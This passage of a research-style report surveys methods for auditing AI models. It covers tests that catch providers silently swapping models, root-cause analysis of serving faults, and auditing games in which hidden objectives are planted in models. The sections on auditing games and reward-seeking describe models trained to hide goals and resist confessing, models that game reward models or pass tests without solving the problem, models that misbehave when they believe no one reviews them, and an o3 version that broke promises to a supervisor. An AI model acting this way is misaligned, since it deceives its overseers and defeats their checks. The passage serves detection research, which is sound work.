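Statistical tests might replace some of this guesswork. An auditor sends prompts to an endpoint (an address where a company serves a model) and checks whether the answers have the expected distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), whose approach later tests followed, collects answers to the same prompts from two endpoints and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different endpoints differ more than answers from the same endpoint, the two are probably not serving the same thing.

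Monitoring a service every hour by collecting whole answers is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token with its log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them and tests whether the averages have changed. On a set of deliberately altered models, it reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The method works only where the interface returns log-probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so.

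Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked some of the companies what had happened. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. In one case, however, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Retraining would be unlikely to cause this, and the researchers think the company had altered the tokeniser.

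*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities, using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts always give the same first token, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences decide which token appears. A small change in the weights or the software is enough to break the tie. To find such prompts, the auditor sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer.

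Suppose an auditor has five prompts with perfect ties and later sends each one three times. If nothing has changed, all three answers to a given prompt agree a quarter of the time, and the answers agree for all five prompts only once in 1,024 attempts. If a change has broken all five ties, they agree for all five every time. Fifteen requests can therefore provide strong evidence of a change. The method still reached an AUC of 0.87 when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

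In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in the public changelog of the company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size. Outsiders could detect this change from the outputs, but they learned what it was from the changelog.

### When honest settings look like a different model

A sensitive test for catching companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model can also flag honest ones, because they serve the same weights with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) groups reduced numerical precision, fine-tuning, an injected prompt and complete replacement under a single alternative hypothesis, so an auditor can't tell from a positive result which of them occurred.

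Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to make the test respond mainly to substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights and uses it to score each answer:

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √( Σ_t σ_t² )

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. H_t is the entropy at that point, which equals the average surprise, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprise. A typical answer from the claimed model has a score near zero. The auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for settings that shift all answers together. Answers from a substitute model tend to remain unusual after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would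 normally produce.

When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. After Mei and colleagues calibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither test ever detected the main substitutes.

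The test still flags some honest changes. One endpoint whose operator openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who treated the test as proof of substitution would have accused the operator of swapping the weights when it had only added a prompt. The test can also miss a real substitution. The detection rate never exceeded 7% when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer and giving long answers.

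*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests that use only a model's text output withstand some tricks by a dishonest company but not others, and that log-probabilities, when available, give stronger guarantees.

### Naming the change from a list

Some tests go further and try to identify which model is running. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, examine relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The researchers repeatedly ask an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies serve as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents on the four models for which the researchers made estimates.

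If the fingerprint doesn't match the advertised model, the auditor can compare it with those of other known models and choose the model most likely to produce the observed choices. This gives the right answer only if the substitute is on the list and the relay hasn't changed anything else. Miao and colleagues state that their test alone can't distinguish a different model from added tools, retrieval or other changes in serving. In their experiments, changing the configuration sometimes made an endpoint fail the test even though the model was the same.

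In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) try to identify a model's configuration as well as the model itself. They built a library of 237 versions of 25 open models, varying the temperature, system prompt, numerical precision and, in a few cases, the weights. They then asked the endpoint for random sequences of two words or symbols and used a classifier to identify the version from how the answers departed from true randomness. With 32 answers, the classifier was right 77% of the time.

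This is isolation in the sense used throughout this report, but only among known candidates. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of the versions out of the library, the method flagged only 41% of them as unfamiliar. Of all the versions it flagged as unfamiliar, 77% were in the library. No such library can contain a new bug in a serving program.

These tests would have been of limited use in Anthropic's two incidents. At the original rate of 0.8%, a sample of 200 requests would have included, on average, fewer than two handled by the wrong servers, unless sticky routing sent the auditor's whole session there. In the spring of 2026, regular probes of the API should not have detected any of the three faults, since all were in the product. But a clean result from the API alongside worse results in Claude Code would have pointed to the product layer, as the direct call does in the signature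 table. The comparison could not have distinguished the effects of the effort setting from those of the deleted reasoning.

### Root-cause analysis with the operator's telemetry

Operators of large websites use automated root-cause analysis, which combines measurements from many components to rank the components by how likely each is to have caused a failure. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 such methods on a small language model service. Four machines ran copies of the model. The researchers injected four kinds of fault, 30 times each, into the three worker machines among them. Each method had to choose among six components, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

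The table shows how often some of the methods ranked the faulty component first.

| Method | Processor overload | Memory leak | Network delay | GPU slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| BARO | 13% | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| BARO with logs and request traces added | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

NSigma did very well on the first three faults using only measurements such as processor load and response time. TraceRCA, which follows the path of each request, did worse than guessing. Several methods regularly and wrongly located the fault in the gateway that receives requests and passes them on, because requests queue there when the workers are slow.

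No method identified the right component in more than 37% of the GPU slowdowns. Scheinert and colleagues halved the power available to the GPU, which made the model generate text more slowly. But the service reserves GPU memory in advance and the recorded utilisation didn't change, so the measurements contained almost no evidence of the fault. A record of power or clock speed might have made it easy to find.

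The methods also received the exact time the fault began, and only one fault was active at a time. An operator may lack these advantages, and Anthropic's engineers had neither in either incident. More importantly, all four faults affected speed or availability. Unlike the compiler bug, none of them made the model give a wrong answer at normal speed.

The faults studied in *LLMRCA*, by Tan, He and colleagues, include ones that lower the quality of answers, such as irrelevant search results and outdated documents. They tested their system on an application that retrieves documents before it answers. The system records the content of each request as it passes through the application, along with the usual measurements, and connects the components in a graph. A neural network trained on normal requests learns to reconstruct these records. When something goes wrong, the parts that the network reconstructs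 badly are the suspected causes.

For faults in answer quality, the system ranked the true cause first in 92.86% of cases when all requests were of a single type. An untrained language model achieved 24.8% in the comparison of agent traces described at the start, but the tasks were different, and this system had learned the normal behaviour of the one application it diagnosed. This approach can find a new fault, such as a document store that began returning the wrong pages last night. It has no obvious way to find a defect that was already present when the engineers collected their normal requests, as a habit trained into the model's weights usually would be.

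## Faults planted in training: auditing experiments

Nobody outside Anthropic could check a diagnosis of Claude Code's faults until the company published its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, give the model to investigators without telling them what was planted, and then compare the investigators' conclusions with the planted habit or goal. Researchers call such a model a model organism, a term from biology, and they call the exercise an auditing game.

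### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. The target model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. Marks and colleagues first trained the target on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just a list of habits. They then trained it not to reveal the objective.

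Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read answers. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training not to confess the objective had less effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often name.

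These teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which helped them more. The two are separate advantages, since a company that runs another developer's open model may have the weights but no training data. Someone who finds a training document about the tastes of reward models has nearly found the answer without examining any activations. Common terminology obscures this difference. For example, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, counts both as white-box access. One team's failure is also weak evidence against black-box auditing, since another team with the same access might have succeeded.

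Language models can also act as the investigator, so the game can be repeated. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the same kind of game, played on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Agents with a newer tool, which translates activations into plain sentences, sometimes succeeded without access to the training data.

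### Fifty-six models with known faults

A single target can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets for *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

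Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either example conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it, then used either a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing.

The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is lenient because someone using the guesses would still have to work out which one to act on.

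| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

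Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format, while prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools and user-turn writing helped the agent when a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs and the tool returned all the results together, but not when the agent had to operate them itself.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models with behaviours planted through documents and the weaker concealment. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on all models with the stronger concealment.

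A better tool can change this ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests an improved way of pushing a model's activations towards honesty. On the two groups of document-planted models, agents found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of cases with this tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. AuditBench's best black-box tool had reached 83% to 87% on the same groups. These results compare particular tools, and so far neither black-box access nor access to activations has a settled advantage on these models.

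The best-performing black-box tools also require control over the raw prompt, which a chat window doesn't provide and an API may not either. For someone like the programmer, the 35.5% that the agent achieved by chat alone is the more relevant figure.

The planting method affected agents' success rate as much as most of the tools did. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on examples with the stronger concealment. In the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

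### When useful evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence of a behaviour without improving the agent's success. Often the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. In other cases it had the evidence but didn't see what it implied. For example, one target model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders found a feature about input and output formats in programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

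Some tools did harm. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent put its effort into investigating them. An ideal reader could have ignored the false reports, but the agent had a budget of 25,000 tokens, and each false lead used up some of it.

A tool can also reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour. Agents using chat rarely caught the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, since they had no particular reason to claim to be one. White-box tools did not help. When the model had to write user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

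### What training on the answers reveals

Answers that look normal can still contain evidence of a hidden behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected answers to general questions from 14 AuditBench models, along with log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They trained ordinary copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which they call students, on this data and then questioned the students.

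The students' outputs contained confessions to the hidden behaviours more often than the originals' did. Under the most direct of three system prompts, the average confession rate was 22% for the originals and 65% for the students, with each student measured at the point in training where its rate was highest. When the original had no planted behaviour, the student's rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours and at most 16.5% for the other two.

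One model becomes more and more peppy as a conversation goes on, which can't show in the single answers that Prasanna and colleagues collected. Its student still described the behaviour in over 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the original. In a separate test that used only the text, removing every answer that openly demonstrated a behaviour did not significantly change the confession rates.

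The logs of these faulty models therefore differed statistically from a healthy model's, even where a reader would have seen nothing wrong. Extracting the difference required a student model trained from the same base model. Most of the gain disappeared with a smaller Llama student, and it also shrank when the original model had the stronger concealment. Customers of a closed commercial model can't train such a student because they have no copy of its base model.

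Someone who can train the suspect model itself has another option. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, write blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect and train the model on them, but let only a fraction p of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it with fewer parameters. They measure this as

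R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, R at 5% of parameters was 0.64 for claiming to have run code that it hadn't run. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for prompts had found triggers for the first behaviour but not for the other two. Nobody had planted any of the three, so this is some of the better evidence that such methods work on natural faults.

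Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models, each with one faulty and one healthy model. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the two apart in any pair, but limited training did so in all five. The pairs were not strictly observationally equivalent, because the right prompt would have exposed the faulty model, which misbehaves whenever its system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers. With limited training, the auditor does not have to guess that prompt but still has to guess the behaviour.

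### Two motives behind the same behaviour

Suppose one model reports honestly because its developers want honesty, while another does so because it has learned to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two motives by changing what the model believes about its grader and its developers. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. The first copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The second copy's documents say the reverse. A model that follows its developers should become more honest in the first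 case, and one that follows its grader should do so in the second.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In early trials, they described the preferences of only one authority, and models inferred what the others wanted. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style.

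Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which they use for their coding-style tests because it doesn't shrink when a rate is already near 0 or 100%.

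| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The same trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations that measured harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between the grader and other authorities grew during training, while gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

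To check the method, Højmark and colleagues planted known motives in three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The method identified all three motives on short Python tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think this copy had learned its motive poorly, partly because the original model already tended to favour the grader. They knew to look for such an explanation because they had planted the motive. If the model's motive were unknown, the same result would look like evidence that it favoured the grader.

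Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be much simpler, but a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The method therefore requires training the model, which is impossible with only a log. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for audits. Even then, the evidence comes from altered copies of the model. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the copies broadly with the originals on unrelated tasks.

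### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find with white-box tools. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations in ways that reveal the topic. Faults that arise during ordinary training, among millions of unrelated examples, may leave no such trace.

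Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the planting method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to make each quirk appear about equally often across methods. An investigator using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the quirk was planted by rerunning part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Success on standard model organisms therefore probably overstates what these tools can do. The best results also required a copy of the model from before the fault, which is unavailable in many real investigations.

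Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model trained to answer only yes or no to questions about buying a car. When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reason, so an auditor learned less from it than from a less damaged model with the same hidden rule. Across 19 of the models by Szablewski and colleagues, a tool that reads likely words out of intermediate activations worked better the closer a model's general knowledge was to the original model's, with a correlation of 0.76. AuditBench's models were also specifically trained not to confess, and a model with a natural fault would not normally have had such training.

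The games also give investigators information they wouldn't have in practice. Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent starts with this information, so it never has to decide whether a fault exists. The success rate therefore doesn't measure false alarms. Anthropic withheld this information in one exercise, where an auditor had to distinguish three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work from two benign ones.

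### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, study behaviours that turned up in real conversations. Their system samples a model's answers to many prompts, picks out an odd behaviour, and has an agent edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with the function randomNum(max, min), and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused it. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and needs no access to the weights.

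Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools help to predict the effect of such edits. A language model read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language descriptions of activations did not improve its predictions. The tools usually revealed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When a fault has been planted, by contrast, an auditor can look for a concept that does not belong there.

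This is good evidence for black-box auditing, but the test favours it. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time and that a clean edit to the prompt could change. They also barred the tools from altering activations, because that would come close to running the experiment.

Black-box auditing does worse when the same text can come from two different states of the model. For example, a model that conceals an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

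An auditor can also find a behaviour without finding its cause. AuditBench has four versions of the flattering model, each with a different training history, and an agent that answers "flattery" gets full credit on all of them. Karvonen and colleagues likewise explain which inputs produce a behaviour, but not which training data or internal computation causes it.

One of their side experiments tested whether models could guess the cause of a fault from a description of the behaviour alone. A model had answered some English prompts in Russian, and an interpretability team had traced this to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Given only a description of the habit, Claude Opus 4.5 included this cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older Opus 4.1 did so every time. But someone would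 still have to look at the training data to find out which guess was right.
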